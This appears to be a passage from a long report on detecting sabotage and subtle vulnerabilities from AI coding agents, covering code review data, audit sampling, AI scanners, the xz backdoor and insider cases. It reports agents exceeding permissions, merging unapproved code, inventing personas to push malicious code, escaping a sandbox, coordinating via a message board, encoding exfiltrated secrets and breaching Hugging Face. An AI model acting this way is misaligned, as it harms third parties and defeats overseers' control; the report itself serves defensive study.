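The habit of merging agents' work without human review may also have been temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for people's own work.

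That improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, whereas 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reader. Agents' work gets less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, and more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer is a useful second reader for catching a misbehaving agent and knows what the task was, but also wants the task finished.

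Review is usually quick. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's and attract less discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's. Codex's drew fewer comments than the other agents' and merged fastest, so an average across all the agents can hide how people treat the others' pull requests. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, most of them without revision.

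Reviewers give more attention to agents' security-related changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* found that merged pull requests of this kind had waited a median of 3.92 hours for review, compared with under seven minutes for the agents' other merged pull requests. The security-related ones also drew more than twice as many comments. This care seems justified, because Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that agents introduced weaknesses in such changes, including injection flaws and code that lets users reach files outside the permitted folder.

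But Rabbi and Turzo classed only about 2% of pull requests (675 of more than 33,000) as security-related. A subtle vulnerability can just as easily be in the other 98%. The change that loosened the online shop's session check also fixed a form that logged customers out, so a reviewer could reasonably have classed it as a usability fix.

### What an approval proves

When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the version of the code and the time, but it can't record whether anyone understood the change. If coding agents are involved, the record may not even show whether a person made the decision to approve.

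*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines code review at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which business customers often ask for as evidence that a supplier protects their data. From 3 October 2026, its GitHub settings required every change to pass the tests and be approved by an account other than the author's before it could be merged into the main branch. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges, excluding automatic dependency updates, met these requirements.

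For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's own account, and an agent had submitted it. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. On 57 of the 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped to write it. An outsider reading GitHub's history would think that two people had been involved in every case. Manji could tell otherwise only because he still had the agents' transcripts.

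When people approved changes themselves, their review could also be superficial. One of the two other engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". One day the engineer approved two pull requests on condition that a particular fix would follow. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

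Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. For example, a reviewer who tested the shop's session check with a session that had expired an hour earlier would see the flaw at once, but one who only read the line and the agent's explanation might miss it.

Manji's agents could also change the rules, because they shared his administrator rights. In late September, before the company enforced the approval rule consistently, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent told only to research and report had merged two pull requests, which the team discovered through a routine query. This evidence comes from one small company, whose manager was questioning his own staff. But agents usually share a developer's account,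 so other companies probably have the same gap.

Clinton describes a case where approval did stop an agent. After a model upgrade, an agent allowed to investigate failures but not deploy fixes asked another Claude instance over Slack to deploy one for it. A human review gate caught the attempt. The gate worked because the agents couldn't approve the change themselves, and the reviewer didn't need to understand the code deeply to see that the request exceeded the agent's permissions.

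Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires, though this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). An approval under Copilot's name at least shows an investigator that an AI gave it, which Bashi's history would not.

### An audit that samples 25 changes

A compliance audit adds another reader, but one who sees very little. Suppose that a company merges 20,000 changes in a year and an auditor picks 25 at random. The chance that the sample includes one particular bad change is

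25 / 20,000 = 0.00125, or 0.125%.

The more changes a random sample contains, the more likely it is to include at least one bad change. If a share *p* of all changes is bad, the chance for a sample of 25 is very close to 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

| Bad changes among 20,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% |
| 20 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 93% |

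Such a sample can expose a control that fails all the time. If all 25 changes followed the rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of the year's 20,000 changes broke it, but more than 2,000 could still have done so. If only one change contains a planted flaw, the auditor would have to draw 19,000 of the 20,000 to have a 95% chance of picking it.

Even then, the auditor would probably pass it. An auditor testing change management asks whether someone approved the change and whether the tests ran first, and the shop's loosened check would meet both conditions. Bashi's agent-submitted approvals would probably pass too. A random sample of 25 of its 263 merges would include about seven of them on average, so an auditor would probably see some, but Manji expects the auditor to mistake each one for an approval by the technical lead.

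A company can improve its chance of catching a serious flaw by sampling the changes where a flaw would do the most harm. If 400 of the 20,000 changes touch logins or payments and a security engineer reads 25 of those, each has a 6.25% chance of being read, fifty times higher than if the engineer picked 25 from all 20,000. According to Clinton, Anthropic logs the reasons for each approval by its automated reviewers and has people review a sample of the approved changes, weighted by risk.

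### Static analysis and AI reviewers

Software can scan every change instead of a sample. Static analysis, the older kind of scanning, checks code against rules for known mistakes without running the code. A simple rule flags calls to MD5, the unsafe password-hashing function in one of the review experiments. A more elaborate rule catches SQL injection by following data from a web form through the program to the database query.

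Rules like these don't become less reliable over a long review, and they would probably have caught both of those flaws. They would do little about the negative number of holidays, because nothing in the form of the code shows that an employee can't buy minus five days. A rule that flagged the shop's edit would have to flag comparisons between two dates, which programs constantly make for good reasons. How much static analysis catches therefore depends mainly on the type of flaw. It tends to miss flaws that depend on what the program ought to allow, which are the ones the Chromium OS reviewers were worst at finding.

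An AI reviewer can work out what the code does and compare that with its purpose. In principle, it can work out how comparing dates affects the shop's sessions and recognise that the bug report didn't ask for this. Anthropic runs such a system on nearly all its own pull requests, alongside static analysis. Several agents read each change, each with a narrow assignment and access to information about past incidents. They must write a proof that a finding is valid, and Clinton credits this requirement with making engineers trust the results.

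Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced the system to customers in March 2026. Before Anthropic introduced it, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. Clinton repeated these figures in August. Neither article separates comments by people from comments by AI, so the increase could come entirely from the new reviewer, and people may be commenting less than before. The figures also don't measure how many flaws review catches, because the 46% of pull requests without substantive comments include both clean changes and changes whose flaws everyone missed.

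The system reported problems in 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. The shop's loosened check would belong to the second group. Small changes contain fewer mistakes to find, so the lower rate doesn't show that the system reviews them badly.

Clinton gives one figure that is closer to a detection rate. The automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. These bugs had already got past whatever review and testing the company had at the time, so catching a third of them is a real gain, but the reviews would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs that mattered most. The true miss rate may be higher, because the reviewers can look up past incidents, and Clinton doesn't say whether the test kept those records from them. The bugs were also presumably accidental, and many may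 have had nothing to do with security.

Anthropic's automatic tests of security rules are better suited to access-control flaws. They can check, for example, that no user can ever read another user's data, and they can send a change for extra human review. A test of that rule would expose the invoice page from the start of this report. For the shop, a test that no session works after its expiry time would expose the loosened check if it tried enough different times of day. Someone has to think of each rule first, but it then applies to every later change, whoever writes it.

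### Flaws in code that people had read for years

The best evidence that AI can find subtle vulnerabilities comes from old code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best scores on CyberGym, an academic test built from real vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% to over 85% between the beginning of 2025 and October 2026. Results on live projects are more convincing, because CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of the flaw to trigger, which is easier than finding one unaided.

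Firefox is an open-source browser that outsiders have searched for flaws for two decades. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 problems that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. In October 2026 pancake, who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, asked Anthropic to scan the tool's code, which runs to over a million lines. Two weeks later he received 372 reports. For years he had used static analysis and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. He had also fixed everything that a rival scanner from OpenAI had found earlier in the year.

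Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an unreleased model, one of the company's strongest, found critical vulnerabilities in even better-defended software. These were in browsers and operating systems, with examples from Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Google, Apple and Microsoft employ many people to look for such flaws. If those people could miss them for years, an ordinary company's reviewers can't be expected to do better, but the company can now scan its code.

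This evidence applies less directly to the shop. The reports on radare2 came with logs from AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. A model looking for such errors can test an attack, and a crash confirms that it has found one. The shop's website would not crash if it accepted a stale session. To recognise that flaw, a model must have or infer the rule for when sessions should end, so its success rate on memory errors gives little idea of how often it would find the flaw.

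### False alarms and findings that nobody fixes

On 2 November, Anthropic's running totals from its search of open-source software listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 6,009 (94.2%) valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that this rate covers only 17% of the candidates. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as valid.

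EconoTimes reports that, as of 26 August, the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates, of which 4,576 were valid. By 2 November, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number valid by 1,433. The newly reviewed candidates can't account for all of the increase in valid ones, so Anthropic must have either changed some earlier verdicts or counted differently.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It points to curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a vast number of products, whose maintainers rejected most of the reports they had assessed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so competes for the same customers' attention. The available false-alarm figures vary enormously:

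| Reports from AI | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments on Anthropic's own changes | Engineers who received them | Under 1% marked incorrect |
| 6,376 candidates in open-source software | Outside security firms | 5.8% not valid |
| 372 reports on radare2 | Its maintainer | No false alarms spotted |
| 34 published reports on curl | Its maintainers | 19 not vulnerabilities, 6 low severity, 9 undecided |

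The results vary partly because the judges applied different standards. Radare2's maintainer checked whether he could reproduce the reported faults, while curl's decided whether a fault put anyone at risk. Anthropic's engineers may also ignore a bad comment without marking it incorrect. The rest of the variation probably comes from how many flaws were left to find. A scanner's precision falls when real flaws are scarce, as a monitor's does when misbehaviour is rare, and curl's developers have already searched their code very thoroughly. A company's new code, which nobody has searched, is probably more like radare2 than curl.

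The scanner also overstates the severity of its findings. KIberblick repeats an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nine in ten findings are rated critical or high, the rating doesn't help a maintainer choose where to start.

Flaws take longer to fix than to find. By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them, or 12%. VulnCheck uses a lower count of 217 because, according to KIberblick, it includes only cases marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Human checking also delays the reports, so nearly 5,000 went to maintainers unchecked, at the projects' request. Radare2's policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which is hard for one man handling 372 reports on a hobby project.

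Meanwhile, other people can find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) states that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days before it publishes any other flaw. Some serious reports had already passed the 90-day limit without publication. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have so far exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, so most of the delay has done no visible harm yet.

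A company that scans its own code is better placed than these volunteers because it can pay people to fix what the scan finds, but it also has to pay for the scan. Augment Code, which sells a competing tool, says Anthropic's Code Review costs $15 to $25 per review and takes 20 minutes on average. Reviewing each of the 20,000 changes in the audit example once would cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and more if the system reviewed every revision. That is much more than an audit of 25 changes would cost, but about the same as employing a few experienced engineers, who couldn't read 20,000 changes carefully.

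### Whether the reviewer misses what the author missed

Automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents, according to research cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). In many of these projects, one AI writes the change and another is the only reviewer. If both use the same model, the same mistaken assumption could produce a flaw in the code and cause the reviewer to accept it.

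Clinton argues that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no data for this. Separate assignments probably help with inattention, since an agent that looks only for access-control flaws won't spend effort on style. They can't help much if the model lacks the information to recognise a method as unsafe, because copies with different instructions will lack it too.

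A second AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Evidence from old code is mixed on whether different models do this. Anthropic observed that models keep rediscovering the same bugs, which suggests that they have similar strengths and perhaps similar weaknesses. But two models that each find most of the flaws will often find the same ones even if their misses are unrelated, so overlap will grow as models improve. In Radare2, Mythos found hundreds of flaws after the maintainer had fixed everything OpenAI's scanner reported, which suggests that the two miss different flaws. Mythos may just have been the stronger of the two, but a company loses little by using a different developer's model for review.

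Having a person check the review agents' findings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An engineer at Bashi who does this can discard false findings but, as Manji notes, may miss the same problems the agents missed.

If an agent plants a flaw deliberately, a reviewer built on the same model might recognise the flaw and let it pass for the same reasons that the agent planted it. A company can test for this by planting flaws of its own. Clinton's team tries to get malicious changes past each new AI reviewer, and a person has to approve the reviewer's comments until the team trusts it. Clinton doesn't report how many of those changes got through.

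## Sabotage by trusted people: the xz backdoor and insider cases

Researchers planted the flaws in the review experiments, and most of the flaws that Chromium OS's reviewers missed were probably honest mistakes. Cases in which people abused legitimate access can help show how deliberate sabotage is discovered. A programmer who sabotages an employer has much the same advantages as a coding agent, including a valid account and a plausible reason to change the code.

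### No confirmed case from a deployed agent

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a deployed coding agent deliberately planting a subtle vulnerability. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a planted flaw can look like a mistake, and a company that found one might not announce it.

*When the Model Turns Hostile* (2026), a personal blog post, claims that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex injected malware into a user's code. The claim is unconfirmed. The post advises reviewers to look for obfuscated code and encoded strings, which are signs of ordinary malware rather than of a missing check.

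The closest well-documented case comes from a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI gave agents a hard cybersecurity challenge, allowed them onto the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

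AISI itself learned of this when its network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. The agent was trying to solve the challenge, and AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

### How Andres Freund found the xz backdoor

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools for Linux. On Debian and several other versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins also loads xz's library indirectly, so a flaw in xz can expose the whole machine.

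From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project. Tan gained the other developers' trust and became co-maintainer with the founder, Lasse Collin, according to The Intercept (2024). Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, effective work by Tan. Releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then carried a backdoor, hidden code that gives an outsider access.

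Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, publicly disclosed the xz backdoor on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds after it.

He found the problem while measuring the speed of some software, not by noticing the delay when he logged in, as he explained in a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024). He wanted his computer to be otherwise idle, but saw that login processes were using a lot of processor time, even though the attempts had the wrong usernames and failed immediately. A profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, traced this to xz's library but couldn't identify the function responsible. He then remembered an odd warning from a memory checker a few weeks earlier, during automated tests of PostgreSQL.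 He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

The usual checks had already produced some evidence of the backdoor. Most of the backdoor was in the project's public history, the memory checker had reported errors in 5.6.0, and some configurations had crashed. These warnings were genuine, but the person who committed the malicious code also handled the complaints. Freund found changes in 5.6.1 meant to work around the errors, and the committer had discussed these "fixes" on several mailing lists. People had seen part of the evidence and accepted the committer's innocent explanation for it.

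If a company sends every bug report straight to a coding agent, an agent that planted a flaw could receive the report about it, remove the symptom and close the ticket. It would be safer to give unexplained crashes and memory errors to a person or to a model from a different AI developer.

Because someone inside the project seemed to be involved, Freund didn't file a bug with xz. He wrote to Debian's security team and then to a mailing list for Linux distributors. According to Red Hat, the company behind one of the affected distributions, few distributions had adopted the two releases, mostly in pre-release versions, and those affected withdrew them at once. Red Hat also reinstalled or rebuilt all of its own machines that ran the affected versions.

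The discovery came in time, but it depended on a side effect of the backdoor, which used extra processor time at every login. A subtle vulnerability usually has no such side effect. Comparing two dates takes no longer than comparing two times, so the online shop's loosened session check would run at normal speed. It would also cause no memory errors, so someone as attentive as Freund would have nothing to investigate.

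### Forty-nine cases of insider sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of sabotage, so it can better show how sabotage usually comes to light than a single famous case can. The study was done for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It covered incidents between 1996 and 2002 in American organisations such as banks, telecoms firms and government offices, and used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each one from the harm back to the original idea. Of the saboteurs, 86% had technical jobs and 59% had already left the organisation.

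| What revealed the sabotage | Share of cases | What identified the saboteur | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irregularity in data or a system | 63% | System logs | 70% |
| A system failure | 42% | The saboteur's network address | 33% |
| Something non-technical, such as a colleague's observation | 13% | Phone records | 28% |
| | | Username | 24% |
| | | Auditing procedures | 13% |

The shares overlap because more than one answer could apply to a case. Ten percent of cases involved both an irregularity and a system failure, so at least one of the two revealed about 95% of the sabotage (63 + 42 − 10). People outside the security staff, including customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents.

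Logs helped most after the sabotage, when investigators were trying to identify the saboteur. Remote access logs were the most useful kind, helping in 73% of the cases where logs identified the saboteur. Investigators identified 75% of the saboteurs by manual procedures alone.

The sample leaves out sabotage that nobody noticed. It probably also leaves out many attempts that companies stopped early, because Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations. Revenge was a motive in 84% of the cases, and a vengeful saboteur has little reason to hide the damage, unlike someone who wants lasting access, such as the person behind the xz backdoor. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to subtle flaws. Companies also keep far more logs now than they did in 2002.

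Newer data cover many more incidents but are less informative about detection. The 2021 edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues) draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Saboteurs inserted malicious code in 42 incidents, modified critical data in 135 and deleted it in 91. The guide's summary charts cover methods and warning signs, but not how the sabotage was discovered. Moore, Collins and colleagues, also at CERT, reviewed 46 sabotage cases and concluded that better practices might have exposed some earlier, but they called the evidence inconclusive.

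### Insiders who changed the code

*Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) found that only 15 of more than 200 insider cases in CERT's database involved programming, which is the work a coding agent does. Some of the 15 closely resemble the planting of a subtle vulnerability.

An IT manager at a state agency disabled one line of code that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function. This let him alter records unnoticed, and his fraud went on for more than two years. The program presumably worked normally for everyone else, and to the security office, a missing notice would look the same as nobody using the function.

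Another administrator, who feared losing his job, hid code that would have wiped critical data from more than 70 servers on his birthday. A programming error stopped it the first time. He allegedly corrected the error and set the code to run a year later, but a colleague investigating a system fault found it first. As with xz, the person who found the code was looking into a different problem.

Some of the organisations had tools that logged every change to critical software, but Cappelli and colleagues report that either these tools let people release code without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes. They argue that proper change controls could have caught all 15 cases before the code went live. That may be too optimistic, since an approver still has to recognise the problem, and reviewers in experiments miss many flaws even when they know to look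 for them. However, a reviewer would have had a fair chance of catching the change to the state agency's code, because switching off a security notice is easy to question.

### Discovery and attribution

Learning that something bad has happened (discovery) is a different task from working out who did it (attribution). In one case that Keeney and colleagues describe, a new administrator noticed someone probing the company's network. Several weeks later, investigators used the server's logs, and then an internet provider's records, to trace the probing to a former consultant's home computer. Nobody would have had a reason to read those logs if the administrator hadn't become suspicious.

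Even good logs may identify an account but not the person using it. xz's history showed which account had committed the malicious files, but Freund had to consider whether someone else had taken over the committer's computer. He thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the "fixes" on mailing lists. In one of CERT's cases, a programmer used his boss's computer and username to add two harmful lines to his employer's main product, so the version history would have shown the boss as the author.

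A coding agent that works under a developer's account causes the same confusion, even without any intent to deceive. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, calls this an "attribution gap". Claude Code's exported events can close much of the gap by linking commits to sessions, but only while the transcripts exist.

The two harmful lines first disrupted customers' services five months after the programmer left, and the state agency's fraud lasted for years. A company that kept transcripts for only 30 days would have deleted them by then, so companies should decide how long to keep transcripts based on how long a flaw might go undiscovered.

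### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

An agent is easier to investigate than a person once someone has a reason to look. After the Tor alert, AISI searched the transcripts of all 122 runs of its challenge, using automated scans and expert readers. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nobody could search Jia Tan's two years of work this way, because the public record contained only code and messages.

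A company can also rerun an agent on the same task, which could help separate a planted flaw from an innocent one. Agents often copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects and found an average security gap of 35.4% between agents working among secure code and those working among insecure code. If an agent stops producing a flaw after someone fixes the nearby code, it was probably copying.

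Questioning the agent is less conclusive. When Vechev had agents explain their choices, they attributed them to following other code in 76.5% of cases and recognised the vulnerability in 69.9%. An agent can therefore recognise that its code is unsafe without having set out to harm anyone.

Reruns are also bad at catching rare behaviour. If an agent plants a flaw in one run out of ten, 20 reruns have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. At one run in a hundred, the chance is only 18%. An agent that can tell a rerun from real work might not plant the flaw during reruns.

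Agents also act much faster than human saboteurs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent's attempt lasted 34 hours, compared with more than two years for xz. The agent never came close to Jia Tan's position of trust, but a company's own coding agent has access from its first day without having to earn it.

Many copies of an agent can run at once, and they can help each other. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A company that catches a human saboteur can start by reviewing that person's work, but if the saboteur is an agent, the company has reason to suspect every session that used the same model.

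Insider programmes also rely on signs that agents don't show. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs had already attracted attention for behaviour such as lateness or arguments with colleagues, and 85% held a grievance. In the incidents that Gardner and colleagues collected, the most common sources of stress were being fired and resigning. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that security staff struggle to find reliable warning signs in people, and argues that knowing what to look for in AI is even harder.

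Losing signs like lateness may not matter much, because saboteurs are so rare that nearly everyone who shows such signs is innocent. What other people know is a better sign: in 31% of the 2005 cases, someone else, most often a colleague, knew something about the saboteur's plans or activities. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is its stated reasoning and its messages to other agents, which a company can read in bulk if it keeps them.

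Tasks that agents can't finish may affect them as stress affects human insiders. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to the agent to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even with correct instructions. Many companies' logs already record repeated failures and blocked actions, so a security team could start with those sessions when choosing which transcripts to read.

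## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the alerts before it

Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 ran into tasks they couldn't finish, as some of AISI's agents had. They got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed related activity three times in the seven weeks before the break-in.

Most of what is known about those warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), appeared the same day. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They can therefore describe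 the scale of the activity and the state of the records, but OpenAI is the only first-hand source on why its staff didn't stop the agents sooner.

### An unplanned message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without internet access. The agents installed software packages through a server inside OpenAI's research network, and that server could reach the internet to fetch them.

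The trouble started earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. OpenAI had not intended agents to use the server for messaging or internet access.

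Hard tasks seem to have driven much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up on a task, and some took more risks the longer they worked.

### What OpenAI noticed, and what it did

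| Date in 2026 | Signal | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | Security alert for a port sweep | An ExploitGym run was using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed | Someone had administrator-level control of the server | Rebuilt the server; resumed tests on 7 July |
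| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | Nothing that pointed to OpenAI's own agents | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security alert for unusual requests involving the package server's accounts | Agents had compromised OpenAI's research network | Stopped the tests; made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July |

In a port sweep, a program tries many addresses on a network to find out which services respond. Intruders do this to find other systems to enter. The alert on 27 June came a day after agents had obtained administrator access to the package server. Responders traced the activity to the right test and worked out how the agents were using the server, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

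OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but one likely reason is that ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so an alert about attacks could look like a normal part of the test. An endpoint rule doesn't take the task into account. The responders knew the task or could have looked it up, but when the task is hacking, it is harder to tell which hacking goes too far.

The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with unauthorised storage areas and changed settings. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the server's manufacturer.

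The response to the compromised server was fast and competent, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, even though one team had seen the board in May and responders had described it eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server accidentally deleted the messages, but it couldn't remove what the models had learned, because OpenAI had trained the main research model during the weeks when the board and internet access were available. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

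### How Hugging Face noticed the break-in

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers by using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. They took a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the intrusion using a language model that sorts its security telemetry and separates real signals from daily noise. A combination of several signals exposed the intrusion, and the security team then cut the agents' network access. The last action that investigators recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

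A later account makes the company's detection look worse. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a detailed timeline of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT services company, reports that several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' severity ratings stayed too low and nothing combined them in time. The two accounts are compatible if the AI triage connected the alerts late. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first signal or of the first human response, so we can't tell how much of the 58 hours was spent on detection and how much on containment.

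The attack was busiest on Saturday 11 July, when the agents carried out 44% of the recovered actions. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this hadn't reliably happened before. The change is sensible, but it only helps with alerts that the software rates as severe, and those ratings were part of the problem in July.

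All three of OpenAI's security alerts also came at a weekend, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its decisions, but agents work through weekends, so a company that runs them needs someone on duty who is allowed to stop them.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the OpenAI agents had done. The company says this took hours rather than the days such work usually takes. The published timeline groups about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters.

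skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed the actions in that total from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, so the total doesn't measure how much Hugging Face's own monitoring recorded. About 4,900 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got into Hugging Face's servers. An investigator with only Hugging Face's telemetry could presumably have reconstructed much less of the attack.

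Two problems complicated the analysis. The commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered from the same logs after working out the encoding.

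### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know which AI model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day to ask whether its data was safe.

On 19 July, a security tool detected agents using the package server's accounts. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research network again, and the alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them after its own breach, and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which he compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at a security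 conference.

Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but didn't know who was behind it, while OpenAI had evidence that its agents held credentials nobody had given them. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, because its records included OpenAI's server name. But the connection was discovered only because the agents carried on after 13 July and set off an alert somewhere else.

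The detection delays varied a great deal, depending on what one counts:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first use the package server to reach the internet, 26 May | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | 54 days |
| Agents gain administrator access to the server, 26 June | Responders discover it, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 58 hours |
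| Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Security alert at OpenAI, 12:03 UTC on 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5.6 hours |

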